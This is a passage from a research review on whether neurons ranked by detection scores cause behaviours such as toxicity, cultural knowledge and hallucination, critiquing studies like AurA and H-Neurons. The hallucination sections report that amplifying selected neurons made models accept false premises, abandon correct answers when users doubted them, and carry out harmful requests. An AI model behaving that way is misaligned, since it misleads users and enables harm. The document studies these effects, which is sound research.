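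This is evidence for marginal scores. The marginal ranking was better than the two joint rankings at finding neurons that the model uses, although it was worse at finding neurons that predict an attribute. One possible reason is that a probe gains little from a second neuron that nearly duplicates the first, so a joint method may rank the duplicate low even if the model uses both. The difference in means also keeps the scale of the activations, which AUROC discards, and a neuron whose activation changes a lot can usually affect later layers more.

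But the test also favoured the probeless ranking, which orders neurons by their difference in means, because each shift was proportional to that same difference. The top-ranked neurons were therefore the ones the procedure would move furthest. Moving every neuron by the same number of standard deviations would have been fairer. A shift of eight times the difference may also push activations outside their normal range. The intervention tests covered only English, Spanish and French. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as the probeless one.

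### Removing groups of neurons

Even for overall accuracy, whether selective units matter more can depend on whether researchers remove units one at a time or together. According to Leavitt and Morcos's second paper, Amjad and colleagues (2018) found that selective units were no more important than others when removed individually, but removing many at once suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy among units would explain the difference.

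Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, removed groups of neurons and measured the damage on the class for which they were selected. They gave three models English-language questions about images from 25 cultural groups, defined mostly by country and language. For each feed-forward neuron, they recorded how often its activation was positive on the questions from each culture that the model answered correctly. They then zeroed the top 1% of neurons for a culture and tested the model on a separate half of the questions.

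Their own selector, Contrastive Activation Margin (ConAct), is

ConAct = P₁ − P₂

where P₁ is the share of tokens on which the neuron is active for its top culture, and P₂ is the share for the runner-up. The neuron counts only towards its top culture. If a neuron is active on 30% of tokens for Irish questions, 12% for French ones and less for the rest, its ConAct score is 0.18 for Ireland. A neuron that is active on 90% of tokens for every culture scores zero.

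The team compared ConAct with a random choice of neurons and three existing selectors. The first selects the neurons that are active most often for the culture. The second uses entropy to pick out neurons whose activity is concentrated in a few cultures. The third selects neurons whose activity for the culture is furthest from their average over all cultures. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the culture used to choose the neurons and on the other cultures.

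| Selector | Qwen2.5-VL, own culture | Qwen2.5-VL, others | LLaVA, own culture | LLaVA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.19 | | −0.50 | |
| Activity | +0.96 | +1.07 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Distance from average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

Removing the ConAct neurons from Qwen2.5-VL led to about one fewer correct answer in every 18 questions about the chosen culture and had little effect on the others. Pangea gave similar results, losing 4.33 points on the chosen culture and 0.72 on the others. The effect was much weaker in LLaVA. There, removing the neurons picked by the entropy selector lowered accuracy the most, but it did so equally for all cultures, so a test on the chosen culture alone would have made the entropy selector look like the best method.

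The comparison between cultures, like Li and Subramani's comparison between tasks, is a stronger control than removing random neurons. The study is therefore good evidence that a marginal score can select a group of neurons with a specific causal effect, at least in two of the three models. It does not show that each neuron in the group contributes, because each group held thousands of neurons, and a few hundred of them could have caused the same loss while the rest were only correlates.

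Removing a group of selective units can also improve performance on the class they respond to. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines neurons that respond to a word's role in a sentence, such as who acted (the agent) or when. Removing the "time" neurons lowered the model's score on time expressions by 2.4% to 4.9%, but removing the "agent" neurons from a medium-sized model raised its score on agents by 14.4%. Each model was fine-tuned after the removal, which gave it a chance to compensate, and each figure comes from a single training run. Still, the result suggests that selective units may not help with the class they respond to, even when the effect of removing them is measured on that class.

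Choosing neurons by their estimated causal effect can produce a much sharper separation between the tasks that ablation impairs and those it barely affects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching to choose neurons in six models. Ablating the neurons chosen for language tasks reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The tasks and group sizes differ from those in the culture study, so comparing the two sets of figures does not establish which selection method is better.

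### Neurons that recur in different models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta Neurons", which have close counterparts in other, independently trained models. They identified these neurons by running two models on the same text and keeping pairs that were each other's best match by correlation. Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but as a smaller share of all neurons. Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed unselective. For language models, the main measure of selectivity was how narrowly a neuron's output vector favours particular vocabulary tokens, so it describes the neuron's output rather than the inputs that activate it.

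In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the team set 2,672 shared neurons to zero, about 7% of the model's 36,864 neurons. As controls, they removed five random sets of 2,672 other neurons each, with the same distribution over layers. Removing the shared neurons harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text much more than removing the controls did.

Like Morcos and colleagues' experiment, this one measured overall damage, but it removed a large group of neurons and found a clear effect. It is only indirect evidence about selectivity, because the team chose the neurons for recurring across models rather than for selectivity. The team theorises that networks dedicate neurons to the most useful features, which would make those neurons both selective and important. The control neurons were not matched for activity, so the shared neurons may have mattered more only because they were active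 more often.

In a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, Dravid and colleagues used the average activation of one shared neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The neuron got an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines missed items and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A neuron without a counterpart, whose top examples also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09. The team used the shared neuron to select training data, and a neuron that only correlates with JavaScript works as well for that purpose as one that causes the model to produce it.

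### Whether single-neuron damage is measurable

A low correlation between selectivity and damage can also mean that the damage measurements are noisy. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested this by estimating how much each neuron matters for reasoning separately on each half of its data. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.059. When neurons were scored in groups, the correlation was 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100.

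Noise on this scale would hide almost any relationship. If the effects measured on two halves of the data correlate at 0.059, then by standard formulas the effects measured on all the data correlate at roughly 0.33 with the true effects. A discrimination score that correlated at 0.3 with the true effects would therefore correlate at only about 0.1 with the measured ones, which is close to what Morcos and colleagues found for handwritten digits. Their networks were far smaller, so their measurements were probably more reliable, but noise could explain a low correlation in any large language model.

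The figure of 0.059 describes the ranking of all neurons, most of which have almost no effect. A few neurons could still have large and repeatable effects, like the one whose activation Ahmad and colleagues swapped to halve a model's preference for true answers. For the many neurons with small effects, researchers can measure the effect of a group of 100 much more reliably than the effect of each neuron, but they then cannot tell which of the 100 are responsible.

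## Does damping the neurons that best detect toxicity make a model less toxic?

Damping these neurons reduced toxicity in all seven models in the main experiment by Suau and colleagues. Their method, AurA (short for AUROC adaptation), weakens every neuron that detects toxic text better than chance, and weakens the best detectors most. This result is the strongest evidence that discrimination scores can help find the causes of a behaviour, because the experiment changes the model using only the scores and then measures what the model writes. It is harder to tell what the result implies about any particular neuron.

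### How AurA works

AurA grew out of earlier work on "expert neurons", meaning neurons whose activation alone is a good detector of some concept. In 2022, three members of the team fixed the top-ranked experts for a concept at their average value on texts about it, and the model began to write about that concept. They also noted that setting the experts to zero failed to remove a concept, but gave no measurements. AurA takes a milder approach. It starts from the AUROC scores described in the first section, which come from 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments. If a neuron's AUROC is above 0.5, AurA multiplies its activation from then on by

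α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

The example neuron in the first section had an AUROC of 8/9 on the six invented comments, so its α is 0.22. Damping reduces its activation from 2.9 to 0.64 on the most toxic comment and from 1.1 to 0.24 on a harmless one. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.51 keeps 98% of its activation, while a perfect detector's activation drops to zero. Since α is the same for all texts, the damped neuron still ranks the six comments in the same order, and its AUROC stays at 8/9. In the models the team tested, the best detectors had an α of about 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90.

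The scaling is applied before the nonlinear function, so it can change a neuron's output even on text where that output is normally near zero. With GELU, a common nonlinear function, an input of −3 gives almost exactly zero, but scaling the input to −0.67 gives −0.17. The team also counts the values in each feed-forward block's output as "neurons", although each is a sum over all the neurons in the block. These values make up a fifth of the 655,360 that the team scored in MPT-7B.

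### The results

The main test used 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening, and its toxicity score is the share of openings with at least one continuation that a classifier flagged as toxic. The team also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts each token about as well as someone guessing among six equally likely options.

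For comparison, the team set the top-ranked neurons to zero. They tried zeroing different numbers of neurons in each model and reported the lowest toxicity they achieved without raising perplexity by 2 points or more.

| Model | Toxicity before | After AurA | After zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA | Perplexity change, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.289 | 0.348 | −0.96 | −0.17 |
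| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | +0.52 | −0.01 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | +0.24 | −0.01 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | +0.34 | +0.06 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | +1.98 | +1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | +0.72 | +0.54 |

AurA cut toxicity by a factor of 2.2 in Mistral-7B but only 1.3 in GPT2-XL. Average scores on five tests of common sense and knowledge fell by at most 2.4 points. The largest drop on any one test was 15.5 points, for Falcon-7B on trivia questions, partly because its answers became longer and stopped matching the expected wording.

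Human judges mostly agreed with the classifier. They compared continuations with and without AurA for 100 openings per model. On average, they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%. The gap was smaller for GPT2-XL, at 28% and 23%. The judges also found the AurA version less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%.

AurA also reduced toxicity when the model was given hostile instructions. An instruction not to say "anything nice" raised the toxicity of an instruction-tuned Falcon-7B from 0.385 to 0.684, and AurA lowered it to 0.272. AurA had much less effect when the instruction was to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", lowering toxicity from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia comments contained too few examples of those traits for the scores to reflect them.

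### Could general damage explain the reduction?

AurA made toxic text much harder for the models to predict, which is one reason to doubt that it reduced toxicity only by making all their writing worse. In Mistral-7B, perplexity rose by 78% on toxic comments and by 12% on Wikipedia text. Some of this difference could come from the informal style of comments, so a comparison with harmless comments would be more convincing.

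The second finding comes from comparing the top-ranked neurons in MPT-7B with random ones. Suau and colleagues halved the activations of the top-ranked neurons instead of using AurA's graded factors. At best, this reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and added 0.92 to perplexity. It worked well for sets of up to about 4,000 neurons. Halving random sets of neurons raised perplexity but barely changed toxicity. The team concludes that the neurons they selected are "toxicity-generating neurons".

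The comparison with random sets shows that the top-ranked set contains some neurons that cause toxicity, but the result would be much the same if most of the set were only correlated with it. Suppose that 1% of all neurons contribute to toxicity, each by the same amount, and that 10% of the 4,000 top-ranked neurons do. The top set then contains 400 causes, and a random set of 4,000 contains about 40. Damping the top set by half would have about ten times the effect of damping a random set by half, even though 90% of the top set doesn't contribute to toxicity. The random sets were also not matched to the top set for activity, so some of the difference may be due to the top-ranked neurons being more active.

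The experiment also doesn't show that neurons with higher scores matter more. AurA assumes they do when it damps them more heavily. A fair test would keep the same neurons and damping factors but shuffle which neuron gets which factor. If toxicity fell just as far, the order within the set would be uninformative. Another test would compare halving the activations of neurons ranked 1 to 2,000 with halving those of neurons ranked 2,001 to 4,000. The team got similar results whether it used AUROC or average precision to rank neurons for zeroing. But both are marginal scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether ranking by causal effect would choose better neurons. A set can also contain real causes and still account for little of the behaviour. A later section covers how much of the toxicity reduction from preference training comes from toxic neurons.

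### The threshold of 0.5

About half of the neurons whose activations are unrelated to toxicity will have a measured AUROC above 0.5 by chance, so AurA would damp them too. This does little harm, because with 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments the standard error of the AUROC is 0.014, and a noise neuron that lands above 0.5 scores 0.51 on average and loses about 2% of its activation. The low threshold works because AurA damps a neuron less the closer its AUROC is to 0.5. In MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron above 0.5, or damping them all by one constant factor, raised perplexity above 1,000 and made the model useless.

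Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, criticise the threshold for a different reason. They scored neurons in four models on comments from the same collection. In each model, 11% to 23% of the neurons scored above 0.5, but only 4% to 9% scored above 0.55. They argue that many so-called experts are indistinguishable from chance, but these neurons are better described as weak. The data included 6,090 toxic comments. With at least as many harmless ones, the standard error is about 0.005 or less, so a score of 0.55 is about ten standard errors above chance.

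In their figures, far fewer than half of the neurons scored above 0.5, though about half would have if most were noise. Something lowered scores across the whole model, plausibly comment length. If the toxic comments were shorter, even neurons that respond to nothing in particular would score below 0.5, as in the earlier example of text length. Chance level for this dataset would then be below 0.5, and AurA would leave some real toxicity detectors undamped. Comparing comments of equal length would show whether length is the cause.

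### Why zeroing the same neurons often fails

If the top-ranked neurons cause toxicity, zeroing them should reduce it more than weakening them. In Mistral-7B it did, cutting toxicity by a factor of 3.7. But in Falcon-40B, zeroing reduced toxicity only from 0.395 to 0.389. In MPT-7B, zeroing small sets of neurons helped slightly, but beyond about 2,000 neurons, toxicity began to rise along with perplexity.

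The MPT-7B results are hard to reconcile with the weighted sum used earlier, in which zeroing a set of neurons has exactly twice the effect of halving them. Halving reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.3 and zeroing by a factor of at most 1.1, although both used the same ranking. The most likely explanation is that zeroing thousands of neurons produces activations unlike any the later layers received in training. The poor result for zeroing is therefore weak evidence against the ranking. Similarly, a large reduction in toxicity can't be credited to the ranking alone, because it also depends on how strongly the method changes each neuron.

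The team could not fully explain why Mistral-7B is an exception, but they suspect its architecture, which, like Llama 2's, computes each activation as a product of two factors. AurA scores and damps each factor separately. If both have an α of 0.5, the product falls to roughly a quarter of its original value, so the same scores lead to stronger damping than in models without this product.

A neuron that detects a behaviour well can also reduce it, as Pomerants and colleagues found in protein models. AurA damps a neuron that makes the model object to an insult as heavily as one that helps to write it. Toxicity fell overall, so the helpful changes outweighed any harmful ones, but a method that accounted for whether each neuron raises or lowers toxicity could leave alone the neurons that lower it.

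### The same rule in models that see images

*SGM*, first released in December 2025, applies AurA's formula to models that read images and text together. Its training examples are better matched than the Wikipedia comments. They consist of 2,163 toxic, model-written responses to images, each paired with a harmless rewrite that stays close to the original in meaning and format. Both versions describe the same image, so a neuron cannot get a high score just by detecting the topic.

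In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut the rate of harmful responses from 45.0% to 4.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the test prompts explicitly asked for offensive language. Refusals stayed below 1%, so they did not cause the drop. The evidence that these particular neurons matter is weaker than for MPT-7B, because there was no control with random neurons and the rule damped a larger share of neurons than it usually does in text-only models.

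A low harmful rate can be weak evidence that the neurons were well chosen. When the researchers applied AurA's factors, computed from text alone, to the same image model, the harmful rate was 6%, the same as for *SGM* on those 313 examples. But 161 of the responses were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for *SGM*, so the low rate was partly due to the model stopping early. The model also kept only 79% of its score on a general test of image understanding, compared with 93% for *SGM*.

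### Comparisons with other interventions

Later methods have often reduced toxicity more than AurA did. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the AurA paper, introduced two of them. Mean-AcT shifts each unit's activation by the difference between its average on harmless text and its average on toxic text. Linear-AcT also rescales the activation so that its spread on toxic text matches its spread on harmless text.

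The difference between AurA and Mean-AcT is clearest for a neuron that is always active. Suppose that a neuron averages 3.4 on toxic text and 3.0 on harmless text, with so little spread that its AUROC is 0.95. AurA multiplies its activation by 0.1, which reduces the average on toxic text to 0.34, far below the neuron's normal range. Mean-AcT subtracts 0.4, which reduces it to the harmless average of 3.0. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, +1 leaves the activation unchanged and −1 replaces it with the harmless value, so the gap of 0.4 equals two units. Mean-AcT therefore has a dose of −1. AurA lowers the activation by 3.06, or about 15 units, so its dose is about −14.

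The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic, with one continuation for each of 1,000 openings. The team applied AurA only to feed-forward layers but tried the other methods on several kinds of layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward layers | Gemma 2 2B, best layers | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layers | Llama 3 8B, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.17 | 4.17 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
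| AurA | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.30 | 0.54 | 2.10 | 1.38 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.30 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 1.35 |

When the layers could be chosen freely, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA. Much of that advantage depends on the choice of layers. When applied to the feed-forward layers of Llama, AurA produced the lowest toxicity and did not reduce accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Linear-AcT reduced it by 3.4 points.

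These results are not evidence that causal scores work better than discrimination scores, because neither rival method measures any unit's causal effect. Mean-AcT shifts each unit by the difference in class means, which is itself a discrimination score. AurA may also lose accuracy because it keeps only each neuron's largest activation. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested Linear-AcT in Gemma, using the maximum instead of the average over tokens resulted in higher toxicity (1.80% versus 0.70%) and almost five points lower MMLU accuracy.

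Suau and colleagues expected AurA to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, AurA barely changed accuracy, which went from 21.1% to 21.2% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 25.3% in Llama. Linear-AcT raised it to 26.0% and 33.2%. AurA's success with toxicity may therefore not carry over to other behaviours.

*LinEAS* (2025) trains the changes in all layers together, so that changes in later layers can adjust for those in earlier ones. Its results depend less on the choice of layers than those of Linear-AcT, which slightly increased toxicity in two models when applied to one type of layer. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that LinEAS cut toxicity in Gemma 2 2B by a factor of 5.5 using little data.

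The objection most relevant to AurA's neurons comes from Shaik and colleagues, who argue that AurA does not distinguish neurons that detect toxicity from neurons that generate it. Their alternative, EigenShift, modifies the model's final matrix, which converts the last hidden state into a logit for each vocabulary token. It splits this matrix into directions and takes each direction's average activation just before the model writes a toxic token, minus its average before other tokens. It then weakens the directions with the largest differences.

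This is still a discrimination score, but it avoids two problems raised in the first section, because the labels describe what the model writes and the measurement comes before the toxic token. The results were mixed:

| Model | Toxicity before | AurA | EigenShift | Perplexity before | AurA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.1% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.2 | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
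| Falcon-7B | 9.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 8.8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 22.1 | 20.6 | 22.0 |

AurA again lowered toxicity in every model, this time in tests by a separate team, but it harmed Llama 2 far more than Suau and colleagues had found. EigenShift also required a very broad change to succeed in Llama 2, where the result in the table comes from deleting 1,024 of the 4,096 directions. Deleting the top 410 left toxicity at 9.2%, and weakening only the top five by a tenth left it at 9.3%. If the highest-ranked directions were the main generators of toxicity, deleting hundreds of them should have reduced it much more than slightly weakening five.

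## Do the neurons that predict hallucination cause it?

Language models often state invented facts, which researchers call hallucination. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. Later studies also predicted hallucination well from small sets of neurons, and one replication found that amplifying such neurons changes the model's behaviour. But repeated searches often select different neurons, and no experiment has shown that suppressing them makes a model hallucinate less.

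### How the search works

Gao and colleagues asked a model each trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, and used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated the answer. They then gave each neuron a contribution score at each token:

cᵢ = |aᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(h)‖

This score is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the block's whole output. Unlike AUROC, it is zero for a neuron whose output vector is zero. But it ignores the vector's direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard towards a wrong answer.

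The team averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all the other tokens. They then trained a probe on all the neurons together, with weights θᵢ chosen to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ |θᵢ|

The second term is the L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons".

This method selects neurons jointly, so in principle it avoids the problem of unit C, the harmless unit that ranked first because it tracked the sum of two causes. Given enough data, a joint regression would give C a weight of zero, because A and B already explain everything C could. But Gao and colleagues had only 4,000 training examples (two averages for each of 2,000 responses), while even one of their smaller models, Gemma 3 4B, has 348,160 neurons. Many different sets of weights can fit so few examples equally well.

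The choice of examples could also confound the result. No question appears in both the right-answer and wrong-answer groups, so the wrong answers are mostly to questions that the model finds harder. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would predict errors even if it did not help cause them. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would avoid this problem, but the team discarded every question that the model answered correctly only some of the time.

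Another possible problem is that some H-neurons respond to answers in general, whether right or wrong. The probe had to separate wrong answers from three other groups of tokens: right answers, the rest of the right responses, and the rest of the wrong responses. A neuron that is active on all answers would separate wrong answers from both groups of non-answer tokens, but would do no better than chance at separating them from right answers. If the three groups were the same size, its AUROC would be 0.83.

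### How well the neurons predict hallucination

Gao and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the percentage of responses the probes classified correctly, for trivia questions and for questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
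|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-neurons also did better in every model on two other sets of questions, one of them biomedical. Overall, they did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the probe used only about nine neurons.

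The advantage of top-ranked neurons over random ones can disappear in larger sets. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, ranked neurons by their individual AUROCs in four models that answered medical questions. The top-ranked neurons predicted hallucination better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and by about 300 neurons the two did equally well. The random neurons all came from the layer where hallucination was easiest to detect, so they were harder to beat than neurons drawn from the whole model.

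Prediction also transfers poorly between very different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the search in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, far below chance.

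Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which predict errors in one domain can predict correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation is that these neurons track which answer the model gives. In five of the six tasks, the model chooses from a few fixed options, and any wrong choice counts as a hallucination. If the model's mistakes are mostly "yes" answers on code and mostly "no" answers on moral questions, a neuron that tracks "yes" would predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions.

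### Amplifying the neurons

Gao and colleagues argue that H-neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one. To test the idea, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the model did each of these things:

- accepted a false premise in a question
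- adopted false information from a passage
- dropped a correct answer when the user doubted it
- carried out a harmful request

All four generally became more common as the factor rose. Each one-unit increase in the factor added an average of about 3.0 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The trend was not always steady, and Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubting users more often at first but less often at higher factors.

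The study used random neurons only in the detection tests, so these results alone cannot show that H-neurons affect compliance more than other neurons would. The four tests also don't measure how often a model invents facts when answering ordinary questions. The team measured accuracy on trivia questions with the neurons suppressed, but used it to help choose the strength of the L1 penalty. That choice favoured sets of neurons whose removal does little harm to accuracy, so the measurement is not an independent test.

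Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* adds the missing control, random sets of neurons, for Gemma 3 4B. In one test, the model read a passage containing false information and then answered a multiple-choice question, with instructions to trust its own knowledge if the passage contradicted it. The model followed the false passage on 64.2% of questions when Nguyen set the 38 selected neurons to zero, and on 70.5% when Nguyen tripled their activations. With random sets of 38 neurons, the figures were about 66.0% and 66.1%.

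*Progress — March 16–25*, Nguyen's report on these experiments, puts the increase at 2.09 percentage points per unit of scaling (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 2.83), compared with an average of 0.02 for eight random sets. The model also accepted false premises 4.8 percentage points more often (1.3 to 8.3) when the activations were tripled than when they were zeroed. The same change in three random sets had no clear effect.

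This is good evidence that the selected neurons influence the model's behaviour, though the random sets may have been a weak control. The L1 probe works on contribution scores and may mostly select neurons with large contributions. If so, tripling them would change the model more than tripling ordinary neurons. Random neurons with similar contribution scores would make a fairer comparison. According to *Current results*, a later page by Nguyen, the whole effect also came from only 138 of the 1,000 questions. On the other 862, the model either followed the false passage at every scaling factor or resisted it at every one.

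The result for harmful requests is less certain. Nguyen first cut each response off at 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had, and found that tripling the activations instead of zeroing them raised harmful compliance by 6.2 points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant (−1.2 to 7.2). When the neurons were set to zero, the model often began with a long disclaimer, and the 256-token limit cut off the harmful material that followed. In later analyses, whether harmful compliance rose depended on the automatic grader Nguyen used, although the harmful answers tended to become more severe.

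Nguyen also tried to change compliance by scaling SAE features that detected hallucination with an AUROC of 0.848. This moved compliance by less than 0.2 points per unit, compared with about 2.1 for the neurons, even though both the features and the neurons predicted hallucination well.

### Why an L1 probe chooses arbitrarily

Suppose that two neurons have identical activations and that the best prediction gives them a total weight of 2. The probe predicts equally well however it divides that weight. The L1 penalty is also 2λ for any split without a negative weight, such as 2 + 0, 1 + 1 or 0.5 + 1.5, so the data give no reason to prefer either neuron.

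Real neurons are rarely identical, but when two are nearly so, an L1 probe tends to give most or all of the weight to whichever fits the training sample slightly better, and a new sample could reverse the choice. If one of ten near-identical neurons causes hallucination and the probe keeps only one of them, it has roughly a one in ten chance of keeping the causal neuron. The two perfectly correlated FTO variants posed the same problem.

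A probe with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, spreads weight across correlated neurons. The penalty is 4λ for a split of 2 + 0 but only 2λ for a split of 1 + 1. If ten near-copies share a total weight of 1 equally, each gets 0.1 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.3. An L1 probe might give the full weight of 1 to one of the ten and rank it first.

A neuron's rank also depends on the strength of the penalty. The top-weighted of Nguyen's 38 neurons had 1.65 times the weight of the next. It fell to fifth under a weaker penalty, which kept 219 neurons with positive weights and raised the probe's accuracy from 76.5% to 80.5%. Under a stronger penalty it dropped out, though the probe was still 69.5% accurate.

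Nguyen also cites the neuron's low individual AUROC (0.590, compared with 0.703 for another neuron) as evidence that it doesn't cause hallucination. This evidence is weaker, because a neuron that causes hallucination can also score near chance.

### Five tests of whether the neurons are unique

In the study described earlier, Cavus and colleagues proposed five tests for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. Three of them examine a single search:

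- whether each selected neuron has a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron outside the set
- whether the search finds the same neurons after resampling the training data
- whether the selected neurons also rank at the top under an L2 penalty

The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. Overlap is the number of neurons that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two sets of ten neurons that share six have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

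| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlated partner | Overlap after resampling | Also at the top under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one strongly correlated partner that the probe left out. L1 selection is arbitrary in this situation, but two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 are not interchangeable, since they share only about half their variance. The strongest correlation was 0.97, which is much closer to a duplicate. It would also help to know how many unselected neurons have such a partner. If most do, the result is true of the whole model and we learn little from it about these neurons in particular.

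The resampling test probably overstates stability. Each resample draws from the same examples with replacement, so any two have many examples in common, and a new set of questions would probably change the selection more. Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability when they retrained their L1 probes with different random seeds. The average overlap was 0.467. The number of selected neurons also varies. Cavus and colleagues selected 9 neurons in one run and 10 in another, while Nguyen selected 38 using the same nominal penalty, model and source of trivia questions. Differences in how the two teams prepared and labelled their data may explain some of that gap.

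The selections aren't random, though. Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected for different sets of questions. Four neurons were in both the trivia and biomedical selections, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share 0.0002 neurons on average. The trivia and web-search selections shared one neuron, and the biomedical and web-search selections shared none. Three of the trivia neurons were also in the biomedical selection for MedGemma, a medical version of the same model.

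Recurring neurons are better candidates for further tests than those that appear only once. But a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would also recur, because any set of factual questions is likely to contain such names.

### What suppression does to hallucination

The remaining test compares suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues report the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly:

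| Model and questions | Normal | H-neurons at zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They conclude that H-neurons have a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. The figures support this only weakly. On trivia, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4. On biomedical questions, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and intervening on random neurons raised it by 1.8, so the random intervention had the larger effect.

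The p-values (below 0.001 for trivia and 0.026 for biomedical questions) compare suppression with the normal model, so they do not show that H-neurons matter more than random ones. They may also be too small. A loss of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500, so the test probably pooled the five runs of each condition. Results varied by less than one point between runs, whereas new samples of 500 questions would typically vary by about two points. The runs therefore seem to have reused the same questions, so pooling them would count each question several times.

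The direction of the effect also counts against the claim that these neurons cause hallucination. Removing a cause of false answers should improve accuracy or leave it unchanged, but suppressing these neurons lowered it. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, which looks more like general disturbance than control over hallucination. However, the study counted refusals as wrong answers. If suppression made the model say "I don't know" more often, it could have invented fewer facts and also given fewer correct answers. Counting refusals separately would show whether this happened.

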